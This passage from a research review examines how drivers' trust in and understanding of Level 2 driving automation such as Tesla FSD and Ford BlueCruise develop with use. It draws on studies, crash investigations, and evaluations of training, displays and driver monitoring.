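Most of the experiments lasted a few hours at most, and volunteers in a driving simulator can't be hurt. Owners drive the same car for years on roads where a mistake can kill, so months of uneventful driving should affect them more than an experiment affects any volunteer. But researchers can't stage emergencies for owners, and they seldom know what an owner expected the car to do just before a crash.

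### How much people use the systems

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, now drives on city streets and neighbourhood roads as well as motorways, but it is still a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver, told the San Francisco Chronicle that he relied on the system about 95 per cent of the time. The figure in the title of TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) comes only from his estimate, which refers to time rather than trips.

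Hashimi also drives for a living, unlike most owners. Uber scores its drivers on things like braking and acceleration, and he says his score rose from 70 to 98 per cent with the system. The score rewards smooth driving and gives him a reason to trust the car, but it doesn't measure whether he would notice a mistake in time.

Some older Tesla owners use the system to keep driving. NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026) describes an 89-year-old in Colorado who barely touches the wheel or pedals on the winding road to her house. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* mentions a 72-year-old who has trouble seeing at night and says her Tesla kept her from hitting a pedestrian.

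These drivers may rely on the car partly because they doubt their own ability, which fits Lee and Moray's finding that people weigh trust in automation against self-confidence. But a driver who can't see pedestrians in the dark can't check whether the car has detected them either, so uneventful night drives are weak evidence that it detects them.

### Six to eight weeks of commuting

A better measurement of use comes from Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, a University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation. The participants had never used advanced driver assistance. The researchers trained them on a Level 2 car and tested them on two stretches of motorway, one more demanding than the other. They then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks while cameras recorded them, and repeated the test afterwards.

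The commuters used the automation more than 70 per cent of the time, and less when driving was more demanding. As they gained experience, the car gave them more warnings, which Strayer and colleagues take as a sign that they were monitoring it less strictly. They also did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks passed. The theory predicts both changes.

However, the increase in other activities did not differ detectably between automated and manual driving. Participants may have become used to the car or the cameras and started behaving as they would in their own vehicles. Without the recordings of manual driving, the increase would have looked like growing overreliance on the automation.

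The motorway tests are also hard to interpret. In the first, drivers seemed to pay more attention to the road with the automation on than when driving manually. In the second, they paid less attention during automated driving on the easier stretch than they had in the first, although recordings of brain activity showed no decline. The drivers were new to the automation and had a researcher beside them, so they may have been unusually careful at first. A fall from that level is less worrying than a fall below the level of manual driving.

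In surveys during the study, participants said they did more things unrelated to driving with the automation on and grew more comfortable letting their minds wander. They also said they knew the risks and chose when to use the system. Their trust in automated systems did not influence how they rated the experience, which is surprising if the theory is right about how central trust is. The researchers tracked how reliance changed over several weeks but did not test how the commuters would respond to an emergency.

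### What users know and assume

Mason, Carney and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users*, surveyed 2,529 US adults about ACC and lane keeping. They compared the quarter of respondents who understood the systems best with the quarter who understood them worst. Most people in both groups understood the basic functions of ACC, but the groups differed in what they knew about its limits. The worst-informed quarter said they were more familiar with the systems and trusted them more than the best-informed quarter did, and the two groups rated their own knowledge about equally highly.

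Mason and colleagues also sorted respondents by knowledge and confidence. Those who knew little but felt confident used ACC and lane keeping most often. The six-month study of new owners found a similar group. Frequent use could make people confident without teaching them how the systems work, or confident people could be quicker to switch the systems on. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

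The best-informed respondents tended to have learned by trial and error, and the worst-informed from the owner's manual. This counts against the idea that people learn limits from manuals and forget them through use. But respondents were recalling how they had learned, and some may have overstated how much of the manual they had read.

Newer systems have more functions that drivers can misunderstand. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (2023) covers Chinese owners' knowledge of systems like XPeng's Navigation Guided Pilot, which can also perform tasks such as changing lanes. It appears to use the same survey of 287 people as Huang and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Only 27 respondents (9 per cent) had a relatively strong understanding of ACC and lane centring, and knowledge of the newer functions was generally weak. "Strong" here means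 compared with the other respondents, because the study used a statistical method to group similar respondents.

The researchers argue that the newer functions are harder to judge from experience. A driver can feel whether the car has kept its speed, but to tell whether a lane change was safe, she has to know what was in the next lane. If she wasn't looking, she may not notice that a smooth lane change forced someone else to brake. Carmakers also tend to sell all the functions under one name, which may encourage drivers to trust them equally.

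A small study in Iowa shows how drivers form expectations about situations they have not experienced. For *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) lent ten drivers a Tesla Model S for a working week. The drivers could use Autopilot only on the divided highway between Cedar Rapids and Iowa City. Afterwards, the researchers asked nine of them what the car would do in situations that they mostly had not experienced.

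Eight of the nine said drivers should not use the system on ice. But four thought Autopilot could go round roundabouts, stop at red lights and respond at intersections. Only two knew it could do none of these. A week on the highway had given the drivers no evidence about these abilities, and the four apparently assumed that a car that drives well there can also drive in town.

Nobody interviewed the drivers before the week began, so they may have held this belief already. They had also all driven cars with ACC. The belief is now closer to the truth for a Tesla with FSD, which can drive through a city, than for the older Autopilot in the study. An owner who changes cars or has watched videos of the newer system could easily have a mental model that is accurate for a different system from the one in their car.

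### When Tesla users step in

*I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) reports interviews with 103 people who used Autopilot or FSD Beta, an earlier version of FSD. The interviews showed that a correct mental model did not guarantee proper use. The driver quoted in the title admitted to using Autopilot "too liberally".

This driver knows that she uses the system too much, so her belief about the car is fairly accurate, but she relies on it anyway, perhaps because it is pleasant or because nothing has gone wrong so far. This is not quite overtrust as the theory describes it, because a driver who believed that the car could handle everything would see no reason to admit to using the system too much. Explaining the car's limits to her again may not help much.

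Using the same interviews, Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, examined why the systems switch off. Many of the reasons involved the driver stepping in before anything went wrong. These were among the most common:

| Reason for switching off | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Turns other than unprotected left turns | 186 |
| Objects and other road users | 149 |
| Driver expected the system to fail | 138 |
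| Motorway ramps, merging and splitting lanes | 87 |
| Heavy or complex traffic | 80 |
| Bad weather | 75 |
| New software or bugs in it | 35 |

These figures show how often people mentioned each reason, not how often they stepped in because of it. A program counted a mention whenever a word for the reason appeared within ten words of a word for switching off, so a talkative person could be counted several times. Respondents came from Tesla groups on social media. Of these, 91 per cent were men and 30 per cent were engineers, so they probably knew more about their cars than most owners do.

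Even so, the drivers interviewed described a different kind of experience from the one that worries researchers most. They had seen their cars make many mistakes and often predicted the next one. Some tested new software to find its limits or stopped using the system for a while after an update.

Errors may become rarer as the software improves. Guy Mangiamele, director of the vehicle-testing firm AMCI Testing, told the New York Times that the technology might go 500 or 1,000 miles before getting something wrong, though this is a rough guess, as Carscoops reports. If errors occur at random, once per 1,000 miles on average, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in a month, but less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing none in five months. Owners would still learn that the car makes mistakes, but they could be well prepared for its usual trouble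 at junctions and have no idea how it would respond to a car stopped on a motorway.

### What investigators learned about drivers' expectations

The NTSB lists the San Antonio driver's experience with his Mach-E among the factors that did not contribute to the crash, meaning that he was familiar with the car. The theory suggests that this familiarity may have been a danger, because over thousands of uneventful miles he may have come to expect a clear road or a car that would brake. The finding of over-reliance fits this explanation, but the investigators had no record of what he had learned from those miles.

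Data from earlier in the trip show that BlueCruise twice alerted the driver to put his hands on the wheel and detected them within two seconds both times. He may have come to rely on alerts to know when he needed to act. He could equally have been paying attention at that point and become distracted later.

The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence for the theory. The NTSB attributes it to alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened, and to distraction due to overreliance on the automation. Investigators estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. They could not interview her or find out how often she had driven the car, which was registered to someone with the same surname. They inferred overreliance from an earlier distraction alert and from the way she seemed to be holding her phone in her line of sight to the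 road. If she had rarely used BlueCruise, months of ordinary driving with it can't explain her behaviour.

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The NTSB preliminarily found that he had switched FSD on but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, 2026). The car was doing more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

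The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, and the evidence about what the driver expected is contradictory. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he told police he had passed out, and his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches may mean he found the system too cautious, but they don't show what he was thinking in the last few seconds before the crash, or whether he was conscious.

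The public may learn little about what the driver was doing in a fatal crash. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) reports another such crash, in which a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man. Tesla's data confirm that its driver assistance was on, but details are redacted. That the system was on doesn't show whether the driver was watching the road or expected the car to stay in its lane.

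NHTSA's investigations mostly concern what the cars do. In March 2026, the agency escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas over concerns that FSD may fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers of it, as Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports. In 2025, it opened another into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using FSD. It also had three investigations of BlueCruise pending when the NTSB published its findings on the Ford crashes, according to David Shepardson of Reuters.

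These investigations could establish that a system has a dangerous limit without showing that drivers misunderstood it. The investigation into visibility fits the theory most closely, because a driver who expects a warning in fog may take the lack of one to mean that the car's sensors can detect what is ahead.

### Wrong about whether the system is on

Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used FSD for years before he crashed into oncoming traffic in 2026. According to Carscoops, he later told reporters that he had wrongly assumed the system was on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car veered into the opposite lane, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion.

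His mistake was about whether FSD was driving, not about what it can do. Because it wasn't driving, he could have understood its abilities perfectly and still crashed. He needed to know which mode the car was in, and one look at the display might have been enough.

Trust still seems to have played a part. Shanahan said that at 20 mph with the system on, "I honestly have zero worries." A driver with more doubts might have left the phone on the floor even if he thought the system was on. Years of experience may have made Shanahan willing to look away, but he was wrong about the mode, so nothing was steering when he did. If the system had been on, he might have picked up the phone safely and become even more confident.

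Drivers have many chances to make this kind of mistake. In Philadelphia, the Ford's records show that it changed mode four times within 27 seconds, less than two minutes before the crash, going from standby to off, back to standby, then to hands-on and finally to hands-free driving. Salehi and colleagues point out that a driver can switch Autopilot off by accident, for instance by moving the wheel, and go on believing that it is driving. The drivers near Gothenburg who mixed up Level 2 and Level 3 made a related error, but with some automation still on.

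Experience could make such mistakes more likely. A driver who switches the system on at the start of every trip may stop checking that it has come on, just as people stop checking that they have locked the front door. There is no good evidence yet that this happens with driving automation, and Shanahan's account is a single case.

### Why crash counts can't test the theory

In the United States, manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, including those that kill someone or set off an airbag, if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. This rule is reasonable for finding defects, but it doesn't take into account what the driver believed. The Katy crash meets the rule's criteria, although the driver had overridden FSD. Shanahan's crash would not meet them if his system had been off for more than 30 seconds, even though he looked away because he trusted the system.

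The counts are also incomplete. Ford reported 35 such crashes between July 2021 and December 2025. It learned of at least 16 from drivers or their representatives, and of at most two from data the car transmitted. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. Manufacturers also differ in how many crashes they report and how they hear of them, so a company that looks harder for crashes can appear to have less safe cars.

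Even a complete count of crashes would need to be compared with how much people drove. Ford's 35 reports cover 17 crashes in the 35 months to May 2024 and 18 in the next 19 months, so the monthly rate almost doubled, from 0.49 to 0.95. Drivers might have become more complacent, but Ford might also have sold more cars with the system, owners might have used it more, or the company might have become better at finding crashes.

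Knowing the distance driven with automation would not be enough to judge its safety, because people choose when to use it. The Utah commuters used it less when driving was demanding. If most drivers do the same, automated miles will be easier than manual ones, and automated driving could have fewer crashes per mile than manual driving without making anyone safer.

The most important missing number is how often drivers step in successfully. Suppose drivers cover M miles with the system on, it reaches a dangerous limit L times per mile, and drivers fail to prevent a crash in a share u of those cases. Then

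crashes = M × L × u.

The theory is mainly about u, but crash reports give only the number of crashes. Ten crashes could mean that drivers caught 990 of 1,000 dangerous situations, which would make them excellent supervisors, or only ten of 20, which would make them poor ones.

Near misses rarely enter any official count. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that, according to its driver, failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. The event became public because the driver talked about it. In San Antonio, the driver of a Chevrolet without cruise control changed lanes just in time to miss the same stopped Honda. Investigators know this only because someone else then hit the Honda.

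Carscoops, citing the New York Times, reports the claim that better driving automation can be more dangerous. This claim also cannot be tested without u, the share of dangerous situations in which the driver fails to prevent a crash. Suppose a software update reduces dangerous situations from 100 to 10 per million miles, and drivers, who now see fewer of them, fail to prevent a crash in 5 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent. Crashes would fall from 1 to 0.5 per million miles, even though drivers would be five times as likely to crash in a dangerous situation. The crash count would seem to contradict the theory, although the theory would be right that drivers had become worse at preventing crashes. The better system would cause more crashes per mile only if u rose more than tenfold.

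## Can training and vehicle design make ordinary experience a better guide?

On ordinary trips, drivers rarely learn where the car will fail, so researchers have tried to supply this information in other ways. The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review of 59 studies of Level 2 systems, recommends clearer interfaces, driver monitoring, and better education and training. Training aims to correct drivers' beliefs before they set off. Interfaces can change what they notice while driving, and monitoring can change how much they watch the road. All three are meant to help drivers act in time when the car does not, but many trials measure only knowledge, trust or the response to a warning.

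### Teaching drivers the limits

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, trained 120 drivers in two experiments. In the first, 60 drivers took a basic lesson on ACC, lane keeping and a Level 2 system, including their limits. One group had only this lesson, another also learned about the driver's role, and a third answered questions and received feedback. Knowledge of ACC improved most with feedback, rising from 62 to 91 per cent, compared with 70 to 82 per cent after the basic lesson alone.

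Everyone then drove a simulator through eight situations, six of which required the driver to switch a system off or slow down. Each training group made the right decision 68 to 72 per cent of the time. Each group made about 160 decisions, so the true difference between any two groups is unlikely to be much more than ten percentage points. But every group had some training, so the training could have improved everyone's decisions equally or not at all.

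Zhang and colleagues programmed the systems to work perfectly in all these situations because they wanted to test judgement rather than reactions. In a dark tunnel, where drivers had been taught that ACC might not work well, only 43 per cent switched it off. A few participants said afterwards that they had sometimes left a system on because they saw no sign of failure. Their experience in the simulator contradicted the lesson almost at once, as months of uneventful driving might contradict a manual. The researchers also marked drivers wrong if they left ACC on but watched the tunnel closely, although that could be safe on a real road.

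Drivers were only moderately good at telling when to switch lane keeping off. About 48 per cent switched it off where the lane markings had faded, but about 22 per cent also did so on a road with clear markings, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.7.

In the second experiment, another 60 drivers learned from a video or in a real car, and either watched a demonstration or practised. Learning in the car improved knowledge more than video did, but neither the setting nor practice had a significant effect on decisions. Only 10 of the 60 drivers recognised that lane keeping could fail when a vehicle ahead hid the lane markings. On a sharp bend with the Level 2 system, 29 of the 30 drivers trained in the car made the right decision, compared with 23 of the 30 trained by video. This was one of nine situations, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

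An earlier experiment, by Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019), did include an untrained group. Drivers who were told how the system and its sensors worked were no better than untrained drivers at identifying when to take over. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, reports the researchers' explanation that drivers find it hard to apply such knowledge to particular situations. For example, knowing that a camera reads lane markings does not help much unless the driver also notices that the lorry ahead is covering them.

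DeGuzman's survey of North American drivers suggests that training matters most before people start using a system. Knowledge of the systems' capabilities affected trust among people who did not own a car with ACC or lane keeping, but had no significant effect among owners. Owners plausibly based their trust on what they had seen the car do, though a survey can't show that driving with the systems caused the difference.

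The tone of a lesson matters as well as its facts. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, researchers described the same Cadillac system to half of the participants as "AutonoDrive", stressing its capabilities, and to the other half as "DriveAssist", stressing its limits. Both versions contained all the important safety information and nothing false. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that, of the 90 participants, those taught about AutonoDrive came away more confident. The name and the emphasis changed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

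Unlike lessons, simulators can let drivers experience limits that Pradhan and colleagues say may be impractical or unsafe to stage on real roads. In their experiment, this experience was associated with better knowledge but not with more interventions. Zhang and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2012 study by Koustanaï and colleagues, in which simulator practice led to safer behaviour than reading a manual alone. However, that study concerned a forward collision warning, and learning to respond to a warning is easier than learning to notice that no warning has come.

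### Showing drivers what the car has detected

Displays could make ordinary driving more informative by showing drivers the system's harmless mistakes. Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021), in *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, tested a head-up display that drew a box around every vehicle a simulated Level 2 car had recognised. It drew no box around traffic cones or motorcycles, so a driver passing a motorcycle in the next lane could learn that the car had not recognised it.

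The display did teach drivers about the system. After two drives, those who had it knew better than the others that the car could not recognise motorcycles. They also answered differently about bicycles, which did not appear in the drives, so some may have worked out a general rule from the objects they had seen. That would be more useful than remembering a single event. The bicycle result is less certain, because the researchers compared the groups on 18 questions at three different times and some differences would arise by chance.

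The display did not make drivers intervene sooner when a car pulled out of a side road (p = 0.56) or cones appeared in their lane (p = 0.64). Some participants were looking at the display when the hazard appeared, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the information it gave them. With only 18 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect.

A box around an object can also mislead drivers, because the system may detect the object without being ready to brake for it. In San Antonio, a box around the stopped Honda might have reassured the driver when he needed to act.

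Other displays show how close the system is to its limits. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023), 40 people used a simulated Level 2 car in three weekly sessions. One group saw only which functions were on. The other group also saw a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as the system neared a limit, with text explaining the cause and what to do. Sounds and vibrations in the steering wheel then signalled that the automation had suspended itself.

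The drivers with the extra information understood better that the system could not handle every bend, scoring 6.2 out of 10 compared with 4.3 for the other group. They also scored higher on whether ACC could brake for a vehicle travelling at any speed, but their score was only 3.8, so even they tended to believe that it could. Their trust rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale between the first and last sessions, while the other group's median change was zero.

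The extra information improved drivers' trust much more than their driving. After the automation suspended itself in fog, drivers who had the information stayed closer to the centre of the lane, at an average distance of about 0.3 metres compared with 0.43 metres for the other drivers. They did no better than the others on bends, on roads without markings or behind slow traffic. Before bends, they spent about five times as large a share of their time as the others looking at the instrument panel, where the information was displayed.

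A display that warns of a car's limits can show only the limits the car can detect. It may be reasonable to trust a car more if it has such a display, but a driver who learns over several weeks that a red cloud on the display precedes every problem could become less prepared for a problem that occurs without that warning.

The display's explanations seem to have worked best when drivers had time to read them. They lasted 20 seconds before bends and 8 seconds before traffic jams, the two situations where the display improved understanding. In fog and where the markings had disappeared, they lasted only 3 seconds, and understanding did not improve. Monsaingeon and colleagues think 3 seconds may have been too short.

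Explaining a takeover request after the takeover would avoid this problem, since the driver would no longer be busy. Kraus's simulator experiments and the in-car assistant experiment measured how explanations affect trust and compliance, but not whether drivers could later recognise the same system limit on their own. Researchers could test this by explaining one takeover to half of the drivers, then recreating the same limit for all of them without a takeover request.

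Clearer displays do not necessarily correct drivers' preconceptions. In the Gothenburg road study of mode confusion, Novakazi and colleagues tested two interfaces, and drivers made errors with both. The researchers concluded that preconceptions were a major cause.

Better warnings help drivers who receive them. Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, had 48 people steer around a truck after a period of simulated Level 2 driving. Drivers steered sooner, more accurately and more smoothly when they heard "left" or "right" than when they heard "look". Warnings that named the free lane worked particularly well. But each driver did this 48 times, and the screens went blank before every hazard, so they knew that something was coming. The result is weak evidence about how drivers would respond if their car failed to detect the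 truck and gave no warning.

### Reminding drivers to watch

A car can monitor its driver without recognising its own limits. IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, notes that drivers' attention tends to fade as they use partial automation, and that many people believe the technology can compensate for distraction. A camera can detect this loss of attention even if drivers keep that belief.

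Current systems react slowly, however. DeGuzman cites American Automobile Association tests in which the systems gave an alert after the driver had looked away for 4.1 to 8.1 seconds on average. At 75 mph, a car travels about 140 to 270 metres in that time. DeGuzman first tried an alert after two seconds, but drivers in pilot tests found it so annoying that the final version waited three seconds.

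A simulator experiment with 40 drivers, also published in a journal as *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), used this system. All the drivers received a visual alert after looking away for about three seconds and a sound after four. One group had no training, a second watched an eight-minute video about the system's limits, and a third watched an eight-minute video that stressed the driver's responsibility. All groups then drove with ACC and lane keeping while a distracting search task was available on a screen.

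Each driver met eight traffic conflicts. In half of them, ACC could not brake hard enough to avoid a collision, and the driver had to intervene without a takeover request. Intervening unprompted is the kind of response that matters most for safety, although the conflicts came with visible clues, such as a slow tractor ahead or a car signalling to change lanes.

Before any clue appeared, drivers who had watched the responsibility video made 75 per cent fewer glances of three seconds or longer at the search task than untrained drivers, and 65 per cent fewer than drivers who had watched the video about limits. Those who took over also did so earlier than drivers in the other two groups. The video about limits had no detectable benefit over no training.

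One reason may be that all three groups had already experienced a limit in a practice drive before the test. The car ahead braked suddenly twice, and the system could handle it only once. The experiment therefore measured what a video adds to recent experience of a limit. A warning about limits might help more if drivers had not just watched the car reach one.

The earlier takeovers did not make the drivers measurably safer. Drivers took over in 250 of 291 conflicts, and training did not change how likely they were to do so or how close they came to the vehicle ahead. The 16 collisions were too few to analyse separately. The video's effect on takeover time was similar whether or not the car could handle the conflict, which suggests that the drivers had become readier to act in general rather than better at spotting when the car needed help.

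Knowledge and trust did not differ significantly between the groups either, so reliance changed without a detectable change in trust, as in the Virginia experiment. But with 13 or 14 drivers in each group, small differences in knowledge or trust could easily have gone undetected.

Since everyone received reminders, the experiment can't show how much the reminders helped. On the Volvo test track, drivers who had reminders and fuller instructions made fewer long glances away from the road than those without them, but more than a quarter still hit the obstacle. Reminders can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but they don't warn that the car is about to hit something.

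The video's benefits may also fade. DeGuzman tested drivers within a few hours of the lesson, and no one knows whether an owner would still make fewer long glances after six months of uneventful commuting.

### When an update changes the car

Manufacturers can now change how a car steers or brakes by sending it new software. Even an owner who learned the old system well may be wrong about the new one.

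Updates also limit what drivers can learn from driving without failures. If an update might change how the car responds to slower cars every month, a driver who meets ten of them a day can never show from her own driving that the failure rate is much below 1 per cent. She could keep her evidence about motorway braking if she knew that an update had changed only the parking function, so she needs the manufacturer to tell her which of her experience still applies.

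Even improvements to an automated driving system can mislead drivers. For example, if an update stops the car from wandering on gentle bends but leaves its response to stationary vehicles unchanged, drivers lose a frequent reminder that the system makes mistakes and may conclude that the whole system has improved.

In *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (2024), Kim found that trying an updated collision warning and intervention system made people more confident in their understanding without improving it. Trying an updated system that helped to control the car improved people's understanding but did not necessarily make them more confident. A likely reason is that a collision system does nothing on most drives, so using it reveals little, while drivers can continually watch a steering or speed control at work.

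Features that stayed the same helped people understand the new system, while inconsistencies between the old and new versions were associated with difficulty understanding it. This suggests that manufacturers should keep a system's behavior as stable as possible and point out what has changed. Kim measured understanding and confidence, so it remains unclear whether drivers with an outdated mental model also respond more slowly in an emergency.

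Describing the changes in the manual is unlikely to be enough. In an older survey by Dikmen, Tesla drivers did not use their owner's manuals, but most checked several sources of information after an update. These drivers were early adopters and may have been unusually curious about their cars. A short message on the first drive after an update would also reach people who don't look for information, but drivers would presumably forget a message about a rare limit, just as they forget the manual.

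### Should the car depend on the driver at all?

Training, displays and reminders all rely on the driver as the safeguard when the automation fails. Victor and colleagues concluded instead from the Volvo experiments that designers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver shares control.

The test-track results give this argument some support. Telling drivers about the system's limits did not prevent crashes in the earlier experiment. The later experiment changed the driver's job by using ACC and takeover requests, and this seems to have prevented such crashes, though the two experiments had different participants.

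Both designs have drawbacks. A car that does not depend on the driver must either handle a stopped vehicle itself or detect the problem early enough to hand over safely, which restricts where it can drive and makes it harder to build. A car that keeps the driver steering lacks much of the comfort that people buy Level 2 systems for.

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested a more radical form of shared control, in which the person drives and the automation takes over only when a camera detects distraction. They compared this backup system with supervised automation and unaided driving. The 91 participants, all students, used a desktop simulator for less than three minutes while doing a memory task. Each student encountered a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle, and the supervised automation drove straight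 at both.

| How they drove | Encounters with a hazard | No attempt to avoid it | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising, hands off the wheel | 26 | 12 | not reported |
| Supervising, one hand on the wheel | 26 | 4 | not reported |
| Driving with backup | 102 | 3 | 45 |
| Driving unaided | 24 | not reported | 0 |

People who were driving, even with a backup, almost always tried to avoid the hazard. The comparison is rough because Cabrall and colleagues used steering and braking records for the supervised drivers but an experimenter's notes for those with a backup. The supervised drivers also looked away from the road more, 75 per cent of the time compared with 54 per cent.

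In the experiment, drivers with an automated backup hit the hazard in 45 of 102 encounters, while unaided drivers never hit it. In 19 of these collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the hazard but could not take back control from the automation. Another 18 resulted from faults in how the system switched control between driver and automation. A better design might prevent many of these collisions, but the experiment shows that a backup can create a new danger by taking over at the wrong moment.

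Cabrall and colleagues also hid the backup from some drivers, reasoning that people can't over-rely on something they don't know is there. Hiding it did not significantly change how long drivers looked away. But three minutes is too short to show whether people would come to depend on a visible backup. Owners would probably notice a hidden one after months of driving, and any who didn't would have no chance to learn its limits.

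Keeping one hand on the wheel helped students who were busy with another task respond to the first hazard. Of the 13 with a hand on the wheel, 2 did nothing, compared with 10 of the 13 with their hands off. At the second hazard, 2 in each group did nothing. On the Volvo test track, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel had no detectable benefit. A hand on the wheel may help mainly when drivers are busy with another task, but the simulators and cars differed in too many ways to be sure.

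One argument for improving drivers' mental models is that it can help with cars already on the road. Manufacturers can't easily turn an existing Level 2 car into one that doesn't need supervision, but they can tell its owner about a 65 mph threshold. Owners who know about a limit can also avoid using the system where they expect to meet it. But drivers then have to learn a long list of limits, remember them for years and keep up with each update. In interviews after DeGuzman's online training study, some people without experience of driver assistance said they had become less interested in using it after learning about its limits.

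For obstacles that appear without warning, the evidence for changing the driver's job is stronger than the evidence for teaching drivers the system's limits. But it is still fairly weak, because nobody has randomly assigned drivers to the two approaches and compared them at the same obstacle. Owners of existing cars could easily watch an eight-minute video about the driver's responsibility before their first drive.
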